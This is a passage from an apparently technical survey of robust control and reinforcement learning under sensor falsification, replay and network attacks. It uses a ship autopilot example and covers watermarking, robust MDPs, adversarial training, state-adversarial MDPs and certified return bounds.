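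Suppose the depth was between 18 and 22 metres at the last step and can change by at most 1 metre per step. It must now be between 17 and 23 metres. If working sensors are accurate to within 1 metre, a reading of 20 narrows this range to between 19 and 21. A reading of 500 is impossible, so the software ignores it. A reading of 17.5 is possible and implies a depth between 17 and 18.5. Either of the two sensors with possible readings could be the false one, so the software keeps both ranges.

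This does not contradict the limit of fewer than half, which applies to a single estimate. A large false reading has no effect, while a small one makes the set bigger. If every state in the set is safe, the ship is safe. If the set includes the rocks, the crew can't tell whether the ship is heading for them. The number of groups to compare grows combinatorially, and Niazi and colleagues offer ways to trade precision for speed.

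### Watermarks against replayed readings

Voting among sensors fails if an attacker controls all of them. Replayed recordings, like those in the Stuxnet attack, can even pass a residual test, because they contain real noise and fit the plant's equations.

Suppose an attacker replays old position fixes to the autopilot of the ship in waves, and the autopilot steers by its filter's estimate. Within a few steps, the estimate settles into the values it had during the recording. The residuals then repeat the old ones, with the same standard deviation of 8 metres, so the detector cannot distinguish them from normal residuals.

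According to *Control-Theoretic Methods for Cyberphysical Security* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2015), injecting a random signal that the attacker does not know (watermarking) can expose a replay. For example, the autopilot could add a random movement with a standard deviation of 4 metres to each correction. The filter includes the movement in its prediction, and genuine fixes reflect it. Recorded fixes instead reflect the movements from the day of the recording, which don't match the prediction, so the residual's standard deviation rises from 8 to about 10 metres. Detecting the difference with confidence would take several dozen readings.

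The watermark increases the ship's normal wandering around the line from 5.7 to 7.3 metres, even when there is no attack. A larger watermark would expose a replay sooner but make the ship wander more. An attacker who can read the commands and knows how the ship responds can add the right response to the recording, which makes the watermark useless.

### Attacks that leave no trace in the readings

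A threshold of zero would not catch every attack, even without noise. Pasqualetti and colleagues describe a model power network with three generators, in which sensors monitor only the first. By changing the electrical load at two points in a coordinated way, an attacker makes the second and third generators unstable while the sensors correctly show the first running normally.

An attacker who can alter both commands and readings has an easier task. Suppose the ship's simple autopilot, u = −0.5y, runs on a computer ashore, which receives position fixes from the ship and sends back corrections by radio. The attacker adds 5 metres to every correction and subtracts the accumulated displacement from every fix. After 20 steps the ship is 100 metres off its line, but the fixes received ashore are exactly what they would have been without the attack.

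*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes all such attacks for linear systems. The combinations of commands and readings that obey the plant's equations exactly form a subspace, so adding two of them gives another. An attack is undetectable from the control station if and only if the false command signal and the displacement it hides from the readings form such a combination. In the ship's case, these are the extra 5 metres per step and the growing displacement. To construct the attack, the attacker needs to know the plant's matrices but not the controller's settings.

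Their main result is that a detector at the plant can tell attacks on the network from disturbances, but a detector at the control station can't. The detector at the plant uses the commands that reach the plant and the readings before they enter the network. Disturbances, noise and faults push this combination off the subspace, while an attack on the network moves it along the subspace, because the plant follows the same equations whoever sent the command. At the control station, attacks and disturbances both appear as departures from the subspace.

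An ordinary residual computed on board can reveal faults but can't detect these attacks, because the ship responds correctly to the command it receives. Li and colleagues instead use an input residual, the difference between the command that arrives and the command that the controller should have sent. A computer on the ship calculates the correct command by applying the rule u = −0.5y to the true fix, then compares it with the command received by radio. After 20 steps of the attack, the two differ by 55 metres, which is the 5 metres added to the command plus half of the 100 metres hidden from the autopilot.

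Without an attack, the difference is exactly zero because both calculations use the same noisy fix. Noise therefore cannot mask an attack, and plant-side data can provably reveal any network attack that changes the plant's behaviour. Li and colleagues also propose a watermark that does not reduce accuracy. The station adds it to the command, and the computer at the plant removes it before the command reaches the actuator.

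An attacker can use the same mathematics to cause false alarms. If the attacker adds an error to a position fix and half of that error to the returning command, the ship stays on course, but the residual computed ashore looks like a serious fault. Li and colleagues warn that this can flood operators with alarms, cut production and trigger needless corrective action.

The guarantee holds only if the plant is linear and the computer beside it knows the controller's rule and any changes to its target. Intruders must not be able to alter that computer, and any report it sends to the station needs a secure channel. When detection has to happen at the station, Li and colleagues add a filter at the plant whose settings the attacker does not know. They argue only that the filter would be hard for the attacker to identify, which is a weaker claim than the one for plant-side data.

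The theory also assumes that the reading is still true when it enters the network. A counterfeit satellite signal violates this assumption by making the receiver compute a false position. The onboard computer then applies the correct rule to that position, and its result matches the command from shore.

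## Reinforcement learning when the dynamics differ from training

A policy trained in simulation may have to control a real machine that has more friction in its joints, a heavier load or weaker motors than the simulated one. It can then fail even with perfect sensors, because its actions no longer have the effects they had in training. Formally, the transition function P of the Markov decision process has changed.

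### The robust Markov decision process

A robust MDP replaces the single transition function with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of transition functions. The aim is to find the policy with the highest return under the worst of them:

max over π of min over P ∈ 𝒫 of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

(γ is again the discount factor, not the worst-case gain.) The set is often a margin of error around the frequencies observed in data. Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that if such a set has a 95 percent chance of containing the true P, the policy with the highest worst-case return has at least a 95 percent chance of earning that return or more.

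Taking the minimum can change which action is best. For example, action A gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, while action B always gives 8. A is better on average, with an expected reward of 9. But if A's probability of success may be up to 0.15 lower, its worst-case expected reward is 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, and B is better. The robust choice switches from A to B once the possible drop in probability exceeds 0.1.

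In longer tasks each choice affects the later ones. The usual approach is to compute the value v(s) of each state, which is the highest return obtainable from it. In an ordinary MDP, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)[r + γv(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum:

v(s) = max over a of min over p ∈ 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′)[r + γv(s′)]

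Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of distributions an imaginary opponent can choose from when the policy takes action a in state s. A program can solve the equation by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 passes are enough to make that error a hundred times smaller.

The equation uses the worst p for each state and action separately. That is correct if 𝒫 allows every combination of these worst cases, a property called rectangularity. Suppose a boat faces the choice between A and B on the way out and again on the way back, and only a steady current is uncertain. A current that lowers A's probability to 0.75 on the way out raises it to 0.9 on the way back, and the two probabilities add up to 1.65 for every current considered. Ignoring the discount, choosing A twice therefore earns 16.5 on average,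 and choosing B twice earns 16. But the robust Bellman equation values A at 7.5 each time, so the policy it gives is B twice. It assumes the worst current in both directions, which would require the current to reverse halfway.

Unlike a steady current, an attacker who can interfere on both legs can do that. Rectangular sets therefore suit tampering better than a fixed modelling error, such as a wrong mass, where they make the policy too cautious.

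Grand-Clément shows that a robust Bellman equation still holds under a weaker condition, in which the opponent's choices are independent between states but may be linked between actions in the same state. The policy may then have to randomise. For example, suppose two actions each give a reward of 10 with probability 0.9, and the opponent can lower the two probabilities by a total of 0.15. Always choosing the same action gives an expected reward of 7.5 in the worst case, while tossing a coin to choose between them gives 8.25. When the opponent's choices are also independent between actions, randomising gains nothing, and the equation takes the simple form above.

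Grand-Clément (2024) proved in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that no other kind of set works in general. For an arbitrary convex set, even calculating the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means no fast method is known and probably none exists.

The best policy may also need memory. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, every second step offers two actions, one of which always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. The set contains only two models, which differ in which action is the good one. With γ = 0.99, the best policy without memory picks each action with equal probability and has an expected return of 24.9. A policy that remembers the first outcome can choose the good action from then on, which raises the return to 49.3. If the set also contains every model in between, memory doesn't help, because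 in the worst case each action leads to the reward half the time.

### From H-infinity control to adversarial training

A walking robot has too many states for a program to list a value for each, so researchers turned to opponents that learn. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues credit Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya with bringing the H-infinity game into reinforcement learning in 2005. Morimoto and Doya's method learned a controller and a disturbance together, without a model of the plant. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues extended it to neural networks, and much of the later work builds on their version, RARL.

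RARL is based on the claim that a modelling error acts like an extra force. Higher friction, for example, is equivalent to an extra force against the motion at the point of contact. A policy that can withstand every disturbing force should therefore also cope with changed physics, without anyone having to list the parameters that might be wrong.

The equivalence is exact only if the adversary can apply the right force in the right place. An extra kilogram on a robot's torso adds about 10 newtons of weight, plus a force that depends on how the torso accelerates. In RARL, the adversary pushes on the one-legged hopper's foot, and the version in *RobustRLlib* limits that push to 5 newtons. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether training against such pushes prepares the hopper for a heavier torso.

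Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Both the policy and the adversary start with random parameters.
2. With the adversary frozen, the program runs simulations and adjusts the policy to increase its return.
3. With the policy frozen, it runs more simulations and adjusts the adversary to reduce that return.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum on a cart, and moving a half-cheetah, a swimmer, a hopper and a two-legged walker. They trained 50 policies per task with different random starts, and compared them with policies from TRPO, the same learning algorithm without an adversary. The best policies earned these returns when nothing disturbed them:

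| Task | Without adversary | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL outperformed TRPO on two tasks even without a disturbance. In linear control, added robustness worsens performance on the nominal plant because the LQR is already optimal there. TRPO is not guaranteed to find the optimal policy, so harder training can improve the policy it finds.

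In their main tests, Pinto and colleagues changed the physics after training. They varied the mass of the pendulum and of the half-cheetah, hopper and walker torsos, and the RARL policies kept clearly more of their return than ordinary policies did across the range of masses. When friction changed, the ordinary policies' returns fell sharply, while the RARL policies' returns fell less. RARL also did better on the hopper and half-cheetah for most combinations of changed mass and friction. In another test, a new adversary learned to attack each finished policy. The RARL policies again did better, although they had trained against adversaries of the same kind.

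The pendulum's adversary learned sensible tactics. It pushed a tilted pole further over when the cart was at rest. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole up.

### When the adversary learns too fast

Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the policy from doing its task. The alternating procedure can also fail. According to *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026), the adversary can converge faster than the policy, which then faces disturbances too violent to learn from.

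Adversarial training can fail even on linear plants with quadratic costs, where the game between controller and adversary has a known solution. Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar studied this case in 2020. Keivan, Havens and colleagues (2021) build on that work in *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* and report that training may fail if both players simply follow their gradients.

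In the ship's game with a limit of 1.25 on the worst-case gain, the solution is the controller u = −1.67x against the push w = 1.07x. Suppose the ship starts one unit off its line and the players take turns choosing their best reply. If the controller u = −kx starts at k = 2, the adversary replies with w = 1.11x, the controller replies with k = 1.66, and one more round brings both to the solution. But a controller trained without an adversary starts at k = 1, where the adversary's payoff is unbounded, as it is for any k up to 4/3.

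If the controller starts at k = 1, the adversary starts with no push, and both improve in small gradient steps, they reach the solution when their learning rates are equal. If the adversary learns five times as fast, its push grows until it equals the controller's correction, at about 1.2, and the ship no longer returns to its line.

### Ways to restrain the adversary

One repair is a double-loop method, in which the program finds the adversary's best reply in full before each update to the controller. The method has a proof of convergence and stability for linear-quadratic games. The ship would still need a starting controller with k above 4/3, because against a weaker one the adversary has no finite best reply. Keivan and colleagues used the method to design controllers for structured uncertainty, the problem behind μ, from simulations of a plant, without giving the program the plant's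 equations.

Other repairs limit what the adversary can do or gain. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) treats training as a game in which one player commits first and the other replies, and it adapts a restraint on the adversary during training. In action-robust methods, the adversary can only replace the policy's action occasionally or mix a small amount of its own action into the policy's. Lee and Lee consider these methods better suited to faulty actuators than to persistent changes in the plant.

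Lee and Lee's own method, CoDRA, changes the objective. The adversary maximises a ratio:

(total cost to the controller) / (total of the squared disturbance)

On a linear plant that starts at rest, doubling the disturbance at every step quadruples both totals and leaves their ratio unchanged, so the adversary can raise the ratio only by changing the pattern of the disturbance. The H-infinity norm is defined by the largest ratio over all disturbances. CoDRA uses the ratio for the adversary it has learned, which may be smaller, so Lee and Lee claim no H-infinity guarantee.

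They trained each method 20 times on two balancing tasks, then removed the adversary and tested the policies with constant sideways forces and with changed masses. On a double pendulum, where a fall ends the run, CoDRA had the lowest cost at every force:

| Constant force | CoDRA's cost | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces in training) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces in training) |
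| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

At a force of 4, CoDRA's pendulum fell in 8 percent of runs, compared with at least 54 percent for the methods in the main comparison. At a force of 6, beyond the training limit of 5, its pendulum fell in 78 percent of runs. CoDRA also had the lowest cost for eight of nine combinations of link masses. The exception was a light lower link with a heavy upper one, where CoDRA's cost was 6.17 and an action-robust method's was 1.65.

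The easier single pendulum gave a different result. The table omits the two action-robust methods, which had the highest costs without any change.

| Method | No change | Largest force | Worst masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance in training | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

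Training with RARL's adversary made almost no difference to the cost under force in these tasks. Training with random masses gave the best result for changed masses and the worst for forces, which is evidence against the idea that one kind of disturbance can substitute for the other. The differences between CoDRA and the best competitor were small enough to be due to chance. The test forces were constant, so neither task tests CoDRA against an attacker who times each push.

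### Sampling the departures instead

The policy trained with random masses is an example of domain randomisation. The designer sets a range for each physical parameter, the simulator draws new values at the start of every episode, and the policy learns to do well across them. Training has no adversary to destabilise it, but the resulting policy depends heavily on the chosen ranges.

Domain randomisation maximises the average reward over the sampled plants, whereas a robust MDP maximises the minimum. In the choice between A and B, if A's probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.75 and 0.9, A's average reward is 8.25. Domain randomisation therefore picks A, while a robust MDP over the same range picks B. The average is the better criterion if the real machine is a random draw from that range, but not if an attacker can set the probability.

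In *RobustRLlib*'s tests, domain randomisation with the learning algorithm SAC was the best online method both when the dynamics changed and when actions took effect late. For the robots, training varied properties such as gravity, body shape and motor strength by only 10 percent either way. RARL and domain randomisation, the methods that disturb the simulated plant, together scored 6.6 points above the same algorithms without disturbances, on a scale where two reference returns mark 0 and 100.

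Averaged over all kinds of departure from training conditions, robust methods outscored standard ones by 10.3 points when the departures were mildest and by 5.1 when they were most severe. When *RobustRLlib* combined several departures at once, the strongest online and offline methods both fell below half their normal score.

### Robustness from randomness in the policy

SAC itself belongs to a family of methods that may add some robustness without an adversary or varied physics. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards the policy for keeping its actions unpredictable:

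J = E[Σ (r(s, a) + αH)]

H is the entropy of the policy's choice of action in each state, which is zero if it always takes the same action, and α sets the weight given to entropy. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, illustrate the effect with a robot that pushes a puck to a goal. Standard training produced a policy with one route, and the puck hit an obstacle added after training. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes, some of which still reached the goal.

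In the choice between A and B, a maximum-entropy policy takes A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/α)):

| α | Probability of A | Average pay as trained | Average pay after A's drop to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly 1 | 9.00 | 7.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 8.73 | 7.63 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 8.52 | 7.74 |

A larger α protects more and costs more, but no α reaches the 8 that B guarantees.

Eysenbach and Levine proved that the maximum-entropy objective, after a transformation, is a lower bound on the worst-case return over a set of changed dynamics. The set grows with the policy's entropy, so the policy is substantially protected only when α, the weight on entropy, is fairly large. The limit on the changes applies to their average across states, so an adversary can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many.

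The guarantee covers a different reward from the one used in training. To obtain it for a reward r, the designer has to train on a more pessimistic reward, based on the logarithm of r plus a term for how unpredictable the next state is. Calculating that term generally requires knowledge of the dynamics, which reinforcement learning is meant to make unnecessary. In practice people usually train on r itself, so the theorem helps to explain why such policies often cope with changes in the dynamics but doesn't guarantee that any particular policy will.

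### Stability that does not depend on the reward

Eysenbach and Levine point out that traditional robust control deals with stability independently of any reward. The LQR, for example, stabilises its plant and keeps its stability margins for every permitted choice of weights. A learned policy lacks this property, because training rewards stability only as far as it raises the return.

Discounting can even make an unstable policy optimal. Suppose a plant's deviation grows by 0.4 percent per step without control, so its square grows by about 0.8 percent. With γ = 0.99, the weight on the cost shrinks by 1 percent per step, so the total cost of doing nothing is finite. If control effort is penalized heavily enough, the optimal policy hardly acts, and the deviation grows forever. Without the discount, the cost of doing nothing would be infinite, and the LQR would stabilize the plant however heavily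 effort was penalized.

A policy can also earn a high return while violating limits that the reward leaves out. In *RobustRLlib*'s tests of a simulated robot arm opening a drawer, a policy trained with domain randomisation scored 99.6 percent for performance, but none of its runs stayed within the budget for joint strain. A method with an explicit penalty for uncertain safety scored the same and stayed within the budget in 84 percent of runs.

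Some researchers build the guarantees of control theory into the policy. *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024) notes that standard algorithms guarantee only practical stability, meaning the state ends up near its target but may not settle on it. Its policy contains the LQR's rule for the region near the target, where the plant is nearly linear, and so has the LQR's stability there.

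*Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020) builds neural network policies with a guarantee that covers a whole set of disturbances. In its tests, these policies remained stable under worst-case dynamics both during and after training, while RARL and the non-robust methods either became unstable or had much larger losses. The policies also outperformed conventional robust controllers in the average case. The guarantee requires the designer to describe the plant and bound the possible errors in that description before training, as in H-infinity control.

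## Reinforcement learning when the observations are false

In a robust MDP, the plant may behave differently from the simulator, but the policy still receives the true state. Real policies receive sensor readings, which can be wrong even when the physics matches training. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) to model this problem. Like other worst-case models, it covers both natural error and deliberate falsification.

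An SA-MDP is an MDP with one addition, a set B(s) for every state s. The set contains the observations that an adversary may put in place of s. Each step then has four parts:

1. The plant is in state s.
2. The adversary chooses an observation ν(s) from B(s).
3. The policy chooses an action with the probabilities π(a | ν(s)).
4. The plant moves on from s, not from ν(s), and the reward depends on what really happened.

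Suppose the ship is 30 metres off its line and B(s) contains every offset from 20 to 40 metres. The adversary reports 20, so the autopilot corrects by 10 metres instead of 15, and the ship ends the step 20 metres off.

The standard model of imperfect sensing is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), which gives each observation a fixed probability in each state. A receiver that errs to the left 50% of the time fits this model, because it errs in the same way whichever autopilot uses it. In a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), by contrast, the adversary knows the policy and picks the observation that harms it most, so changing the policy also changes the observations.

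Fixing one side turns the problem into a familiar one. If the adversary is fixed, the policy faces a POMDP, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, point out, and a memory of past observations then generally helps. If the policy is fixed and has no memory, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the false observations. A program can then calculate the policy's worst-case value by repeatedly applying

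v(s) = min over ŝ ∈ B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a)[r + γv(s′)]

where the sum runs over actions a and next states s′. This evaluates a given policy. Finding the best one is harder, even with only three states.

### Three states and a coin toss

Zhang and colleagues' example has states 1, 2 and 3 in a circle. In each state the policy can stay or move to the next state. Moving from state 1 earns a reward of 1, and so does staying in state 2 or 3. The other choices earn nothing. Without an adversary, the best policy moves from state 1 and stays in the other two. It earns 1 at every step, and with γ = 0.99 its return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

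If the adversary can report any state as any other, it reports state 2 when the plant is in state 1, and state 1 when the plant is in state 2 or 3. The policy then makes the wrong choice between staying and moving in every state, so its return is zero. A policy that chooses by coin toss earns a reward half the time, for a return of 50. The adversary can't reduce that return, because the policy ignores the observation.

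An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. Here, a deterministic policy that stays for some observations and moves for others always earns zero, because the adversary can trigger the wrong action in every state. The only other deterministic policies are always staying and always moving. The table compares these two with policies that ignore the observation and stay with a fixed probability.

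| Probability of staying | Return from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

No row has the highest number in every column, and no other memoryless policy is optimal in the usual sense of being best from every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, so it would have to stay with certainty whatever the adversary reports there, including state 1. But then it would never leave state 1, where even the coin toss earns 50. If the designer specifies how likely each starting state is, a best policy does exist, but it depends on those probabilities.

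The coin toss is robust because it ignores the sensor. A policy with a memory and access to its own rewards could do much better. It would stay once, move on if that earned nothing, and then stay for good, which earns at least 99 from every state. The reward would be a second source of information that the adversary does not control, like radar on the ship with a false satellite fix. In practice, the simulator usually calculates the reward, so a policy running on a real machine no longer receives it.

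These policies are short tables of probabilities, so the weakness does not come from neural networks. The 2021 paper shows the same with a policy that crosses a grid to a target. An adversary that can only misreport the policy's position as a neighbouring cell makes it run into a trap repeatedly. The paper's remedy, ATLA, trains the policy and an adversary in turns, as RARL does, but its adversary falsifies observations instead of applying forces. ATLA also gives the policy a network with memory.

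### What a small shift in the actions can cost

The coin toss loses nothing because its action probabilities never change. Zhang and colleagues generalise this into a bound. They measure the shift in the policy's actions by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. For a policy π,

loss of value ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward) × (largest shift)

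The largest shift is the maximum over all states s and all observations in B(s).

With γ = 0.99, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900 and the constant is about 19,800. For a shift of 0.01, the bound on the loss is therefore 198 times the largest reward. But the total return cannot exceed 100 times the largest reward, so if rewards are never negative, no policy can lose more than that. The bound is informative only for shifts below about 0.005. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 times the largest reward, the shift must be below about 0.0005.

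The actual loss depends on the task. Suppose a policy for the three states stays with probability 0.49 when it observes state 1 and 0.50 otherwise. False observations can change its action probabilities by at most 0.01, and the worst adversary lowers its return from about 50.3 to 49.3. The loss is much larger for a robot on a narrow beam that earns 1 per step until it falls and nothing afterwards. If false observations raise its chance of falling at each step from 0 to 0.01, its return drops from 100 to about 50.

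With rewards between 0 and 1, no task can lose more reward than the beam at this shift. At each step, the attacked policy has at least a 99 percent chance of taking the action it would have taken without the attack, and on the beam the first deviation ends all reward. So the bound is about four times too high for the worst possible task and about 200 times too high for the three-state example. It certifies almost nothing, but it gives a reason to train policies whose actions shift less.

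### Penalising sensitivity to the observation

A more obvious defence is to falsify observations during training and let the policy learn to cope. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the learning algorithm PPO on three simulated walking robots, and compared it with a penalty on the shift. These are the returns without any attack:

| Robot | PPO | False observations in half of training | Penalty (random search) | Penalty (relaxation) |
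|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 174 | 3,523 | 3,704 |
| Walker | 4,620 | −11 | 4,912 | 4,487 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 234 | 6,624 | 6,401 |

Training on false observations ruined the policies. The penalty reduced natural return little or not at all, clearly improved the humanoid's performance, and preserved much more of the return under attack.

PPO's policy draws each action from a Gaussian distribution whose mean μ(s) comes from a neural network. For a single action with standard deviation σ, the penalty is

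Σ over visited states s of max over ŝ ∈ B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))²/(2σ²)

Each term is the relative entropy between the action distributions for the true and the false observation, which limits the total variation distance between them. The designer multiplies the penalty by a chosen weight and adds it to the usual training objective. The bound depends on the largest shift over all states, while the penalty adds up the shifts only in states that the policy has visited. A low penalty is therefore weak evidence that the shifts are small in states that only an attack would lead to.

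For every visited state, the program has to find the worst observation in B(s). Ordinary gradient ascent can't start from the true state, because the difference and its gradient are both zero there. One solution is to add random noise to each gradient step, which finds a harmful observation, though perhaps not the worst. The other solution, convex relaxation, replaces the network's nonlinear parts with simpler upper and lower limits to calculate a range certain to contain the output for every observation in B(s). This range is wider than necessary, but shrinking it also limits the true maximum difference.

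The method has versions for other algorithms. For a policy that never randomises, the penalty is the distance between the two actions. For a deep Q-network (DQN), which scores a few possible actions and takes the highest-scoring one, the penalty applies when a false observation brings another action's score close to the top score or above it. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) found that the penalty nearly doubled PPO's training time on the half-cheetah. It also reports that existing code for the random search contained an error, which later projects copied.

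On the ship, the penalty favours a weaker response to the sensor. Suppose the autopilot commands −ky on average, with σ = 5 metres, and sensor errors can reach 10 metres. With k = 0.5, a false reading moves the command by up to 5 metres, and each state contributes 0.5 to the penalty. With k = 0.25, each state contributes 0.125. With k = 0, the autopilot ignores the sensor and the penalty is zero.

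But with a constant error of 10 metres, the ship ends up 10 metres off its line whether k is 0.5 or 0.25. The smaller k only makes it drift there more slowly. The penalty therefore limits the effect of a false reading in a single step, but not the cumulative effect of the same error over many steps.

Andam and colleagues criticise it on these grounds. Their method, Advis, estimates the return of whole episodes under attack by taking episodes recorded in normal training and giving more weight to those that an attacked policy would have been more likely to produce. Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three robots they tested, but on the hopper its return without an attack was 2,600, compared with 3,555 for the penalty.

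### When a false observation leaves the best action unchanged

The adversary in the three-state example is extremely powerful, since it can report any state as any other. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, considered a weaker one. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected return obtainable after taking action a in state s. Their condition is that every observation in B(s) has the same best action as s itself:

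argmax over a of Q*(ŝ, a) = argmax over a of Q*(s, a) for every ŝ ∈ B(s)

The ordinary optimal policy is then also an optimal robust policy. It takes an action that is best in the true state whatever the adversary reports, so its return does not fall, and no policy can achieve a higher return.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, then built the condition into the model by removing from B(s) every observation that violates it. They call the result the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP) and say it differs negligibly from the SA-MDP in complex tasks. They conclude that robustness need not reduce natural return.

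Taken literally, the condition is very strong. Suppose the state is a position along a line, and B(s) contains every position within 10 metres. Then positions 0 and 10 must share a best action, positions 10 and 20 must too, and so on to the end of the line. The same action is therefore best everywhere, so the policy needs no sensor.

The 2024 paper argues that the condition fails in very few states, mainly those near a boundary where the best action changes. It estimates their share as roughly ε^d, where ε is the size of the perturbation and d is the number of state variables. That share would be tiny, but the estimate holds only if the boundaries are isolated points. Such a boundary is usually a surface, and the share of states within ε of a surface is proportional to ε.

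A controller may also spend most of its time near such a boundary. Suppose the ship can only steer left or right, in a corridor that extends a kilometre to each side of its line. The best action changes at the line, so position errors of up to 10 metres can reverse it only within 10 metres of the line, which is 1 percent of the corridor. But a ship that wanders around its line with a standard deviation of 3.5 metres spends more than 99 percent of its time within those 10 metres.

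A better argument for the ordinary optimum is that mistakes near a boundary often do little harm, because the two actions are almost equally good there. If Q* changes by at most L per metre, the policy loses at most 2Lε of value per step when an observation is wrong by ε metres, or 2Lε/(1 − γ) in total. The ship drifts a few metres too far, and then even the false reading shows which side of the line it is on. The argument fails where the value changes abruptly, as at the edge of the beam.

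Trained policies are much more fragile than this suggests, and the 2024 paper explains why convincingly. Standard training reduces the average error in the estimate of Q*, which can leave large errors in small regions. For example, an estimate might give the wrong action in strips 1 centimetre wide, one every 10 metres. It is wrong at only 0.1 percent of positions, so random noise rarely moves the reading onto a strip, but an adversary who can shift the reading by 5 metres can always reach one. The paper proves that an estimate can have an arbitrarily small average error and still be vulnerable almost everywhere. Its method, CAR-DQN, therefore trains to reduce an approximation of the largest error.

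Even if an optimal robust policy exists, a training algorithm still has to find it. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that researchers have not explored this optimisation problem thoroughly.

### Certified limits on the return

A certificate is a lower limit on performance that holds for every attack within a stated budget, including untried ones. The simplest kind covers single actions. Zhang and colleagues used convex relaxation to check whether changing each pixel of a video game by up to 1/255 of its range could alter their DQN policy's action. For the policy trained with the relaxation penalty, they ruled this out in every frame of Pong and Freeway, 98.4 percent of frames in BankHeist and 47.5 percent in RoadRunner. For the ordinary DQN, they could not rule it out in any frame.

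If every action in an episode is certified, the return is certified too. One uncertified frame breaks the guarantee, because a different action leads to frames that the check never covered. If the uncertified frames in BankHeist occurred at random, the first would come after about 60 frames.

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) certifies the return itself. The method adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy receives it. An attack then only moves the centre of a random distribution, and two Gaussians with nearby centres overlap heavily. If the return exceeds some level with probability p without an attack, it exceeds that level under attack with probability at least

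Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − b/σ)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the budget b is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the episode. Applying the formula to every level of return gives a limit on the average return. The designer can estimate p by running the policy, without analysing the network or the plant. The adversary may choose each error in response to what has happened so far.

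Suppose the ship's autopilot adds noise of σ = 10 metres to each fix and still completes 99 percent of its voyages inside the corridor. The guaranteed share under attack is 91 percent for b = 10 metres, 63 percent for 20 and 25 percent for 30. Each budget covers the whole voyage, so b = 10 spread evenly over 100 fixes allows an error of only 1 metre per fix. An error of 10 metres in every fix needs b = 100, for which the guaranteed share is practically zero. Noise of 100 metres would bring b/σ back to 1, but the autopilot would then be steering by nearly random positions. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports this trade-off in its experiments: more noise made policies more robust, but too much lowered the reward.

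That paper also derived tighter limits at larger budgets by searching over all distributions of episodes within a given distance of the normal one. *CROP* (2021) added limits on percentiles of the return, and a limit that holds in every episode instead of on average.

In September 2026, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended the 2023 method to designers who want to avoid bad outcomes. They score a policy by

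(1/β) log E[exp(β × return)], with β < 0

The risk-sensitive controller uses the same criterion, but for costs instead of rewards. In the earlier choice between actions A and B, with β = −0.2, A's score falls from its average of 9 to 7.5, below the 8 that B guarantees.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Run the smoothed policy many times without an attack and record the returns.
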